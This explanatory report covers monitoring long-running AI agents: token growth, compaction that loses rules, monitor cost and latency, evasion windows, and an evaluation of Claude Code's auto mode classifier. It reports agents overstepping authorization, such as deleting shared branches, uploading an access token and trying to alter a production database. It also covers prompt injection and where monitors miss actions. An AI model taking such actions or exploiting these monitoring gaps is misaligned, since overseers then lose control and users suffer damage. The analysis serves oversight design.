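# Monitoring Long-Running AI Agents in Real Time: Limits of Latency, Context Length and Cost

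## Long-running agents and the ways of monitoring them

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, run experiments and do office work, and many of these agents now work for hours or days without a person watching each action. Instead, a second system, called a monitor, examines the agent's behaviour and can raise an alert, pause the work or block an action. The monitor is often also a language model, because the agent's record is mostly text and is too long for people to review. That record can run to millions of tokens (a token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of an English word). It may be more than the monitor can read at once, and even when it fits, reading it takes time and costs money. Operators therefore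 have to work out which ways of monitoring are still feasible.

### The agent loop and its growing record

Almost every agent runs on the same loop. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes it as the model reasoning, calling a tool and observing the result. The model repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. A program called the harness carries out the tool calls and returns the results. For example, if the task is to repair a failing software test, the model requests a run of the test, and the harness runs it and returns an error message. The model then asks for the file mentioned in the message, writes a correction and requests the test again. An action together with its result is a step, and one continuous run on a task is a session. The transcript is the full record of a session: the instructions, the model's reasoning where it is available, the actions and the results.

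Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, a test of how well agents carry on from a shortened history, write a transcript as an alternating sequence, τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T), where each a is an action, each o is what came back from the tool, and the last action ends the task. The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so the harness sends it the whole history every time. If the instructions take up L₀ tokens, the input after n steps is

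Lₙ = L₀ + (|a₁| + |o₁|) + … + (|aₙ| + |oₙ|),

where the bars stand for length in tokens. Nothing in the sum is negative, so the input only grows. According to *CTXAgent* (2026), a study of agents that manage their own history, this re-sending is the dominant cost of a long session.

Tools account for most of the growth. *CliffCompaction* (2026) found that tool results made up 56% of the input tokens of an agent working on command-line tasks and tool calls another 28%, while the agent's own thoughts made up only a small share. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that tool results were also the largest share in real users' sessions. Tool results mix ordinary prose and code, which can be shortened, with exact values such as file paths and identifiers, where one wrong character can break a later action. A monitor therefore has to read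 mostly file contents and program output, in which the detail that matters may be a single path.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of its four latest models as of November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. How soon an agent fills its window depends on the task. In the sessions that Chen and colleagues collected, software repairs averaged about 8,800 tokens over 19 rounds of action and result, and office tasks averaged about 122,800 tokens over 58 rounds. At those rates, about 450 and 2,100 tokens per round, a window of one million tokens would last about 2,200 rounds of software repair or 480 rounds of office work.

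A fast agent can make more than 600 tool calls an hour, or over 6,000 in ten hours. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) timed an agent loop built on a small, quick model and found that only 3.1% of actions took more than five seconds and none took more than thirty, so the average was under six seconds. Larger models take longer between actions and make fewer calls.

Developers report sessions well over ten hours long. Moonshot AI's July 2026 *Kimi K3* announcement describes a 48-hour autonomous run in which the model designed a small chip, and The Decoder reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours optimizing code without help. Anthropic says that its Claude Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks. But a longer session does not necessarily produce a longer transcript. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders spare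 parts. The agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, and then waits three weeks for the goods. Its transcript may still be shorter than one from an afternoon of programming.

### Compaction

As the input nears the window's limit, the harness has to shorten it, or the session fails. It can truncate the input by cutting off the oldest part, but more often it uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the harness prompts the model to summarize its work so far, discards the old context and continues from the summary. Most harnesses do this when the input reaches 90 to 95% of the window.

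Some services act much earlier. In Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation, from May 2026, the default trigger is 150,000 input tokens. Past that point, the model writes a summary, and the service puts it in a special block and drops all earlier messages from later requests. The default prompt instructs the model to record the state of the work, the next steps and what it has learned, with the stated purpose of continuity. It does not include a request for an account of past conduct that an overseer could use. Some variants are gentler. According to *CTXAgent*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code first trims old tool results and moves large ones out of the context. OpenAI's Codex keeps the most recent user messages unchanged.

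Compaction can happen many times in one session. Salle and colleagues tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT models on tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. On average, the agents compacted 15 to 28 times per run when the trigger was set at 160,000 tokens, and two times or fewer when it was set at 380,000.

After a few hours, a session has two different texts, and it matters which one a monitor gets. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) separates the session's log, which keeps growing, from the "working view", the bounded text that the model receives at a given step. The agent cannot reach anything that the summary in its working view leaves out, even if the raw log is still stored on disk.

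Rules are among the things lost when an agent's context is summarised. In one task studied by Salle and colleagues, an agent must rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation. The opening message forbids copying the original or using the internet, and requires the agent to write its own implementation. On average, about one of these three rules was missing from the first summary and about two by the tenth. The goal survived much better because the agent could find its own progress in its files, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. In real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Summaries can also distort information, and Chen and colleagues saw tentative findings turn into settled ones.

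Suppose an agent is told not to download certain source code but does so in its ninth hour. A monitor that reads only the agent's current context may miss the violation if the rule is no longer there. The full transcript contains the rule but doesn't show whether it was still in the agent's context when the agent acted. A careful investigation needs both texts to determine whether the agent forgot the rule, which calls for a reminder, or disregarded it, which calls for a stronger response.

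Neither is certain to be available. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so an outside monitor cannot read what the agent carries forward. OpenAI's documentation also suggests dropping older items after a compaction to keep requests small. An operator who wants a monitor to see the early hours of a session has to save that part of the record separately.

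### Three limits on a monitor

A slow monitor either delays the agent or falls behind it. If the agent waits for each check, a five-second check doubles the running time of a loop with five seconds between actions. If the agent does not wait, the monitor can fall behind. When an agent acts every five seconds and its monitor needs ten seconds per step, the monitor has only reached the thirtieth minute after an hour, and the gap keeps widening. Some deployments allow more time. *Bistable by Construction* points out that long reasoning, software builds and human approvals routinely take more than a minute, and Prakash's purchasing agent waits two days for its manager, which gives a monitor that long to read.

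The evidence also has to fit in the monitor's context window, and the monitor has to be able to interpret it. Compaction lets an agent keep working after its window fills, but it doesn't shorten the full transcript the monitor has to read. An agent that has filled its window five times has a transcript nearly five windows long, while a monitor built on the same model has only one window, and its own instructions and reasoning take up part of that. Lin and colleagues tested their system on conversation histories of ten million tokens, which no current model can read directly. They add that the length a model can use reliably is far smaller than its nominal window, so a transcript that fits may still be too long to judge well.

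Reading a million-token transcript once costs between $0.10 and $8 at Anthropic's current input-token prices, depending on the model. A monitor that starts again from the beginning after every step rereads the early steps hundreds or thousands of times, so its cost grows much faster than the transcript. Monitoring overhead is the usual measure, defined as the computation spent on monitoring as a share of the computation being monitored. With an overhead of 10%, every $10 of agent work requires $1 of monitoring.

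Easing one of these limits often makes another worse. A stronger model may interpret a complicated transcript more accurately, but it tends to cost more and respond more slowly. Splitting the transcript lets each piece fit in the context window, but a rule and its violation may end up in different pieces.

### When the monitor reads, and what it reads

Within these limits, a designer makes two choices, one of which is when the monitor reviews the agent's actions. In synchronous monitoring, the agent waits for the monitor's verdict before its action takes effect. In asynchronous monitoring, the agent keeps working while the monitor follows with a delay, which may be a few seconds or a week. In the extreme case, the monitor reviews a session only after it ends.

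The other choice is the material. The monitor can read the whole transcript. It can read only what is new since its last look and carry forward a score, a note or a cached state from earlier, which is incremental monitoring. It can read some of the steps or sessions and skip the rest (sampled monitoring), or it can judge condensed accounts in place of the transcript itself (summarization-based monitoring). The choice of material does not settle the timing, and each pairing describes a system that somebody could build:

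| The monitor reads | The agent waits | The agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| everything so far | a full rereading before each action | a full rereading every ten minutes, or once at the end |
| only what is new | a check of the next action, with notes on the earlier ones | a running score that trails the agent by a few steps |
| a sample | a stop at randomly chosen actions | a review of one finished session in twenty |
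| a summary | a check of the next action against a digest of the session | a nightly reading of the day's digests |

Activation probes and escalation can be combined with any of these methods. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numerical activity inside a model as it runs, rather than the text. In escalation, a cheap monitor reads first and passes whatever it flags to a more expensive monitor or to a person.

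### Evasion window, recall and false-positive rate

To compare such designs one needs to know how much they catch, how late, and how often they raise a false alarm.

The evasion window is the stretch of steps or minutes in which an unwanted action can take effect before the monitor reads it, or without the monitor reading it at all. For example, if a monitor reads every ten minutes and an agent deletes a database one minute after a reading, the monitor won't read the deletion until nine minutes later. Asynchronous reading creates a window as long as the delay. Sampling and summaries leave some steps permanently unread, so the window for those steps has no end. A synchronous monitor that reads every action in full has no evasion window, though it can still misjudge an action.

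Recall is the share of actual bad cases that a monitor catches. If 50 sessions contain a forbidden deletion and the monitor flags 40 of them, its recall is 80%. Late catches count too, so a monitor that finds every deletion the following morning has 100% recall even though it prevented none of them. A recall figure therefore means little unless the evasion window is reported with it.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, so 100 alarms over 10,000 harmless actions is a rate of 1%. Whether that is tolerable depends on what counts as a case. At 600 actions an hour, a rate of 1% per action produces about six false alarms an hour, and if the errors are independent, the chance of a harmless hour with no alarms is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or roughly one in 400. A rate of 1% per session produces about one false alarm per hundred harmless sessions. Recall is higher per session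 than per action when a misdeed takes many steps, because a monitor that misses most of the steps can still catch the session by flagging one.

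## What it costs to monitor a ten-hour session: a worked example

Suppose an agent works for ten hours and takes 1,000 steps, one every 36 seconds. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, which ends at two million tokens. These numbers are illustrative, and real steps vary a great deal in length, but the step size is of the right order. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analysed two public collections of real coding sessions, in which the transcripts came to roughly 1,200 and 1,600 tokens per step. Those sessions averaged fewer than 90 steps, less than a tenth of the number here. The monitor's job is easier in this example than with agent loops that act every six seconds, because it has more time for each step.

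### Tokens read

The most thorough monitor rereads the whole transcript after every step. If each step adds s tokens, it reads s tokens after the first step, 2s after the second, and ns after step n. Over the session that makes

s + 2s + … + ns = s·n(n + 1)/2.

With s = 2,000 and n = 1,000, the total is 1.001 billion tokens, about 500 times the length of the transcript itself.

The total grows with the square of the session's length because a longer session has more readings and each reading is longer on average. If the agent works for twenty hours instead of ten, the monitor reads four billion tokens, four times as many. Within the ten-hour session, the monitor reads about 10 million tokens in the first hour and 190 million in the tenth, though the agent does the same amount of work in both.

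Rereading less often greatly reduces the number of tokens the monitor reads. If it rereads everything after every k steps, it makes n/k readings, which total s·n(n + k)/(2k) tokens. For k = 50 that is 21 million, roughly a fiftieth of the total for rereading after every step. The total still grows nearly with the square of the session's length, so a session twice as long takes nearly four times as many tokens to review. In incremental monitoring, the monitor reads each token once, so the total is s·n = 2 million and grows in proportion to the session's length.

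Both kinds of rereading outgrow the context window halfway through the session. At step 500, five hours in, the transcript reaches one million tokens, and a monitor with a window of that size can no longer read it whole. On GPT-6 Astra, which has a lower input limit, this happens after step 461. The totals of 1.001 billion and 21 million tokens therefore assume a window twice as large as those models offer. They still show that a larger window alone would not make constant rereading affordable. With today's windows, the monitor has to split or condense the second half of the session, which adds further costs.

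### Prompt caching

Those totals assume that every token costs the same, but providers do not charge that way. A language model's computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that begin with the same text require the same computation for that text. Prompt caching stores this computation and reuses it. With caching, the monitor's input at step 400 is still 800,000 tokens long, but the model has to process only the newest 2,000 from scratch.

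Park and colleagues write the price of one call to a model as

C = p_r·R + p_w·W + p_u·U + p_o·O,

where R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the number written to it, U the input that bypasses it and O the output, and each p is the matching price per token. Writing to the cache usually costs somewhat more than ordinary input, and reading from it costs much less. A common price for a cached token is a tenth of the full one.

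For the monitor that rereads at every step, only 2 million of the 1.001 billion tokens are new. The other 999 million, or s·n(n − 1)/2, are repeats. At a tenth of the price, and leaving aside the small surcharge for writing, the session costs the equivalent of

2 million + 0.1 × 999 million ≈ 102 million

full-price tokens. Caching has cut the bill to about a tenth, but the repeats still make up nearly all of it, and they still grow with the square of the session. A twenty-hour session would cost the equivalent of about 404 million.

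Savings in practice tend to be smaller. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a test of 500 agent sessions on models from three providers, found that caching cut costs by 41 to 80%. The discount applies only to repeated input, so it saves the most in sessions that consist mostly of repeated input, like this one.

The cache also works only if the new request matches the old one exactly from the first token on. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompt caching*, gives the example of a timestamp inside the text to be cached. Because the timestamp differs on every request, nothing matches and the customer pays to write the cache each time. A monitor's prompt should therefore start with its fixed instructions, continue with the transcript in order, and end with anything that changes.

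Cleaning up the transcript can backfire for the same reason. It seems sensible for a monitor to delete an old file listing that no longer matters, but everything after the gap then loses its match. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, work out when a deletion pays for itself. If the deleted piece has B tokens, S tokens come after it, R requests remain and a cached token costs a fraction c of a new one, deletion saves money only when

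R·c·B > (1 − c)·S.

Suppose the monitor deletes step 100 from its prompt when the agent is at step 400. Then B is 2,000, S is 600,000 and c is 0.1, so the deletion would need more than 2,700 further requests to break even, but only 600 remain. Yang and colleagues found the same effect in agents. Hiding all but the ten latest tool results made runs 19 to 25% cheaper when cached tokens cost the full price, but when they cost a tenth of it, hiding the results raised the cost by 87% for one model and 116% for another.

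Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and each use renews it for free, so a monitor that reads every 36 seconds keeps it from expiring. If the agent then spends ten minutes on a software build, the cache expires and the operator must pay to write the whole history to it again. A one-hour cache is available, but writing to it costs more. The monitor also can't normally use the agent's cache, because each model has its own, according to the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent. Even if both run on the same model, the monitor can't use the agent's cache if its prompt opens with its own instructions, because the cache works only for prompts that begin the same way.

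### The bill in dollars

Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, and Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small model meant for fast, high-volume jobs such as classification. Anthropic listed these prices in December 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | Haiku 5.5, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 8.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
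| Writing to the five-minute cache | 10.00 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Writing to the one-hour cache | 16.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Reading from the cache | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Output | 40.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

For the transcript alone, without the monitor's instructions or its answers, the ten-hour session then costs:

| The monitor reads | Tokens | Fable 5.2, no cache | Fable 5.2, cached | Haiku 5.5, no cache | Haiku 5.5, cached |
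|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything, at every step | 1,001 million | $8,008 | $220 | $499 | $51 |
| everything, every 50 steps | 21 million | $168 | $36 | $10.46 | $2.87 |
| each token once | 2 million | $16 | no repeats | $0.20 | no repeats |

The top two rows again assume a context window large enough to hold the whole session. The row for every 50 steps uses the one-hour cache because the readings are half an hour apart and the five-minute cache would expire between them.

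Fable's cached input price is a fortieth of its new input price, compared with the usual tenth. At a tenth, rereading at every step would cost about $819 instead of $220. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, the fraction is a twentieth. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for new input, the same as Fable, and $0.40 for cached input, so the same monitor would cost about $420. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon costs $4 for new input and $0.20 for cached input, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

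Long inputs can carry a surcharge, too. Haiku's price rises fivefold once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which happens at step 51 of this session. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reports that OpenAI doubles the input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, a length this session passes in its second hour. A monitor that reads in small pieces never reaches these thresholds. On Haiku, rereading at every step without a cache therefore costs 2,500 times as much as reading once, although it uses only 500 times as many tokens.

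The table leaves out some of the costs of reading the transcript once. A monitor that checks each step separately needs its instructions every time. Sending 3,000 tokens of instructions 1,000 times adds three million tokens, more than the transcript itself contains. On Fable, the instructions cost $24 without caching and $0.60 with it. A 100-token verdict per step adds $4, which brings the total with caching, including reading the transcript, to about $20.60. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the output costs $24 in all, more than reading the whole transcript. On Haiku, the session with short verdicts costs about $0.28.

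Operators pay less if they can wait for results. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a 50% discount for batch processing, in which customers submit many requests together and collect the answers later. The discount combines with caching. Reading the session once on Fable in a batch would cost $8. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra for background requests that may take up to two hours, and 40% off for those that may take up to eight. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also lists a fast mode, which is up to two and a half times as quick at double the standard price and would bring the cost of the same reading to $32.

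These amounts will soon be out of date. Fable 5.1, the previous version, cost $10 per million input tokens, and Haiku 4.5 cost $1, ten times its successor's price for short prompts. Price cuts lower every cost in the table, but the ratio between the cost of rereading and the cost of reading once stays mostly the same.

### Delay and the evasion window

A synchronous monitor that takes two seconds per check delays the agent by 2,000 seconds over the session. This is 33 minutes, or 5.6% of ten hours, but the monitor leaves no evasion window. If the agent took a step every six seconds, the same checks would make the session a third longer.

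Two seconds is realistic only for short inputs. Epoch AI measured the time between sending a request and receiving the first word of the answer, on inputs up to about 900,000 tokens, and fitted curves to the results. Nearly all of the input was uncached, and the Claude models answered without reasoning first. This session reaches 900,000 tokens after step 450, and at that length the curves give about 12 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5, 21 for Claude Opus 5 and 29 for GPT-6 Astra. The delay that doesn't depend on length is about half a second for Sonnet 5 and 1.6 seconds for Opus 5, so either model can check one new step and give a brief verdict in roughly two seconds. A monitor that reasons first would take longer at any length.

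If the agent had to wait while Sonnet 5 reread the entire uncached transcript before each of the first 500 steps, the fitted times would add 58 minutes to the first five hours. With Opus 5, they would add 104 minutes. Caching should shorten these waits considerably, though recent measurements are scarce. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, published in the Claude 3.5 era, reported that caching cut the time to start answering a 100,000-token prompt from 11.5 seconds to 2.4. By Epoch AI's curve, Sonnet 5 now takes about 1.8 seconds for a prompt of that length with almost no caching, so the old figures are a poor guide to how much time caching saves today.

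How the wait grows with input length differs between providers. In a standard design, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the input length. Epoch AI found clear signs of this in OpenAI's models, while the times for Sonnet 5 grew in a nearly straight line and those for Opus 5 were noisier but consistent with one. If a window of two million tokens existed, extending the curves would put the wait at the end of this session at about 26 seconds for Sonnet 5 and 89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. These estimates are well beyond the range Epoch AI measured, and the institute treats its own extrapolations as a stress test, not a forecast. With 89 seconds per reading and 36 seconds between steps, a monitor using GPT-6 Astra would have to run several readings in parallel to keep up.

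An asynchronous review every 50 steps adds nothing to the agent's running time. It leaves an evasion window of up to 30 minutes plus the time the monitor needs to read, which is another 21 seconds or so for Opus 5 late in the fifth hour. An unwanted action at a random moment would go unread for about 15 minutes on average. Shortening the interval narrows the window, but for a monitor that rereads everything the price rises almost in step:

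| Everything reread every | Tokens read | Longest wait before a reading begins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 11 million | 60 minutes |
| 50 steps | 21 million | 30 minutes |
| 10 steps | 101 million | 6 minutes |
| step | 1,001 million | 36 seconds |

An incremental monitor can check more often at little extra cost. It reads two million tokens of transcript whether it checks after every step or every fiftieth, so only the repeated instructions and verdicts add cost. At the prices above, checking every step with Fable instead of every fiftieth costs about $4.50 more over ten hours. It also cuts the wait from half an hour to a couple of seconds, if the monitor starts as soon as each action is complete. The weakness of an incremental monitor is that it reads step 900 without step 100 in its context, so anything it needs to know about step 100 has to be in its notes.

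### The monitor's bill beside the agent's

Whether $20 is a lot depends on the cost of the agent, which also rereads its context at every step. Suppose the agent also runs on Fable 5.2, writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, and compacts its context every 450 steps, when it reaches 900,000 tokens. Excluding the summaries and the harness's instructions, it reads about 414 million tokens from the cache over the session, which costs $83. Writing the new text to the cache costs $20, and the agent's output costs another $20. The total is about $123, two thirds of it for rereading.

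That proportion is close to what researchers have found. Yang and colleagues cite data from 8,058 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache. At a tenth of the full price, the cached tokens made up 61% of the bill. Park and colleagues found that this share grows with context length, reaching 53% in one group of sessions and 73% in another. The agent in the example rereads each token about 200 times, which is also plausible. In one run recorded by *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 processed 1.2 million fresh tokens and 185.4 million from the cache, so it reread each token about 150 times on average.

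During the first 450 steps, while the transcript still fits in its context window, a Fable monitor that rereads everything at every step and gives short verdicts costs about $51. The agent costs $58 over the same steps, so monitoring adds 88% to the agent's bill. If a large enough window existed for the full session, the monitor's reading alone would cost $220, or 179% of the agent's bill, because the agent's input shrinks at each compaction while the monitor's keeps growing.

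Reading each step once on Fable, with short verdicts, costs 17% of the agent's $123 cost. Adding 500 tokens of reasoning per step raises this to 33%. Reading once on Haiku costs about 0.25%, so price is hardly a reason to leave any step unread. However, these prices don't show how much a small model misses. Escalating flagged steps from Haiku to Fable would add little to the bill as long as Haiku flagged few of them.

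The percentage overhead of monitoring depends on how much the agent itself costs to run. If the agent compacted at 150,000 tokens, its own bill would fall to about $55, and the same $20.60 of monitoring would add 38% instead of 17%. Park and colleagues built tools that cut agents' costs by up to 35% with little loss of accuracy, for example by batching tool calls and trimming their output. A 35% cut to the $123 agent's bill would raise the overhead from 17% to 26%, with no change in monitoring costs. A fixed overhead target, such as 10%, therefore becomes harder to meet as agents get cheaper to run, unless the monitor gets cheaper at the same rate.

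The bill is also hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt the same 500 software repairs four times each. For a given model and task, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases runs of the same task differed 30-fold in tokens. The models' forecasts of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use, at best 0.39, and were systematically too low. If a session takes twice as many steps as expected, a monitor that reads each token once will cost twice as much as planned, and one that rereads everything at every step will cost four times as much.

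## Checking each action before it runs: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is a synchronous monitor built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before the agent runs a shell command or takes another action that could do damage, it waits for a second language model, the classifier, to allow or block the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview. On August 14 it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

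The classifier takes the place of a person. Claude Code's older default asks the user to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share had reached 97% by August. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they probably approved many commands without reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

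Anthropic keeps a log of what its own agents have done wrong. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. Anthropic calls such agents overeager because they were working on the user's task but went further than the user had authorized. The company tuned the classifier mainly to catch this behaviour and honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy.

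### Which actions skip the check

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows all actions that only read or search, and most edits to files in the project directory. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

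Exempting edits keeps ordinary programming fast, and Anthropic argues that users can review them later through version control, which records each change to a project's files. The classifier still checks edits to sensitive files inside the project, such as the agent's own settings, which Anthropic's documentation lists as protected paths.

The user's permission rules can leave a larger gap in the checks. Someone tired of approval prompts may have told Claude Code to allow every Python command, which would let almost anything run unchecked. Auto mode suspends rules that broad but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests. Even a narrow rule can allow a command with a destructive argument, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, though each of those commands then has to wait for a decision.

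### A quick verdict, then a reasoned one

The classifier's first stage produces a single token that marks the action as blocked or allowed. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs; otherwise, a second stage reads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding whether to block it.

The prompts for the two stages are identical until the final instruction, so almost all of the second stage's input comes from the cache. Most of the second stage's extra cost comes from its reasoning.

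In Anthropic's tests, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and 0.4% remained blocked after the second. Out of 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage would flag 85, and the second would clear 81 and block four. If each piece of reasoning takes 500 tokens, reasoning about all 1,000 actions would take 500,000 output tokens, while the two stages together would take about 43,500, or 91% fewer.

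Anthropic has not said how many seconds the check adds. It described the effect on cost and latency as small in its launch announcement, and it mentions an extra round trip to the server before the action runs in its documentation. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the check as part of the agent's own model request, so no separate call is needed.

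### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool results from the classifier's input. The current version also leaves out calls that only read or search, and adds the project's instruction file, where users write standing rules for the agent.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input because it could mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. Tool results are also removed because a web page or file may contain planted instructions (prompt injection), which cannot mislead a classifier that never reads them. The agent does read tool results, so a separate detector scans them and adds a warning when one looks like an attack.

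Anthropic also based this choice on experiments. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and the tool results. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because its input did not include their requests.

Removing tool results makes the input much shorter. If tool calls make up 28% of the tokens, as in the sessions that *CliffCompaction* measured, the ten-hour example contains about 560,000 tokens of them, which fit in a one-million-token window. If the classifier reread all the calls so far before each of the 1,000 steps, it would read 280 million tokens, 72% less than with the full transcript.

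Compaction shortens the input further, because the classifier no longer receives the older parts of the conversation that compaction removes. If the agent compacts every 450 steps, the classifier's longest input is about 250,000 tokens and its total input is about 116 million. These are upper estimates, since many actions skip the check and each check sends only part of the transcript.

The same compaction can delete a rule the classifier needs. If a user writes "don't push" in the first hour, the classifier will block the agent from sending its changes to the shared repository for as long as that message stays in its context. Anthropic warns that the boundary can be lost when compaction removes the message, and recommends a deny rule in the settings for any restriction that must hold.

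Without tool results, the classifier also lacks facts about the agent's surroundings. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. A command's effect may also depend on files that the classifier has not read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only the build files, but in another the project's own script makes the same command delete the source code.

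To measure the effect of this gap, Wu and colleagues built an alternative that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a model what changed, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. They installed it in Claude Code in place of auto mode's classifier and kept the agent and the judging model the same. On 682 tasks in which a careless response to a reasonable request does harm, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the share fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both the agent and the judging model came from other companies, so these results reflect auto mode's design more than the model Anthropic deploys.

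In a separate setup, outside Claude Code, Wu and colleagues measured a median delay of 3.2 seconds per verdict, plus about half a second to run an allowed command in the isolated copy. For 1,000 commands, that adds up to roughly an hour, or 10% of a ten-hour session. Most of the delay comes from the model's verdict, which took just as long without the report. The method cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as data sent over a network, so the copy has to stay cut off from outside systems.

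Anthropic has since restored some of the missing evidence. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and shows the classifier the result. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. Anthropic made these additions after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% across Apollo's two sets, one of which Anthropic never saw.

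### Error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, used to measure false positives. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 generated attempts to send sensitive data out, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
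|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. These account for more than half of the final misses in both sets of dangerous actions. According to Anthropic, the classifier usually recognized the danger in the cases it missed but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions but found none that did more good than harm.

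Seventeen percent of 52 is nine actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on unnoticed ones.

Error rates are much higher when the user's request is less precise. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and do not regard the two results as contradictory. Their test dates from April, before Anthropic gave the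 classifier more context, but it shows that the miss rate depends strongly on how precisely the user states the request.

### The comparison with human approvers

For the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The researchers then tested auto mode on the same commands.

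The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, just six more than auto mode's 937.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked it about 5% of the time. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

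Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but those who reached the fiftieth request may have been quicker to click from the start. The flat rate for auto mode is also weaker evidence than it looks for an agent that works all night, because fifty requests is a small part of a 1,000-step session. The published results also do not cover inputs of several hundred thousand tokens or sessions that have gone through compaction.

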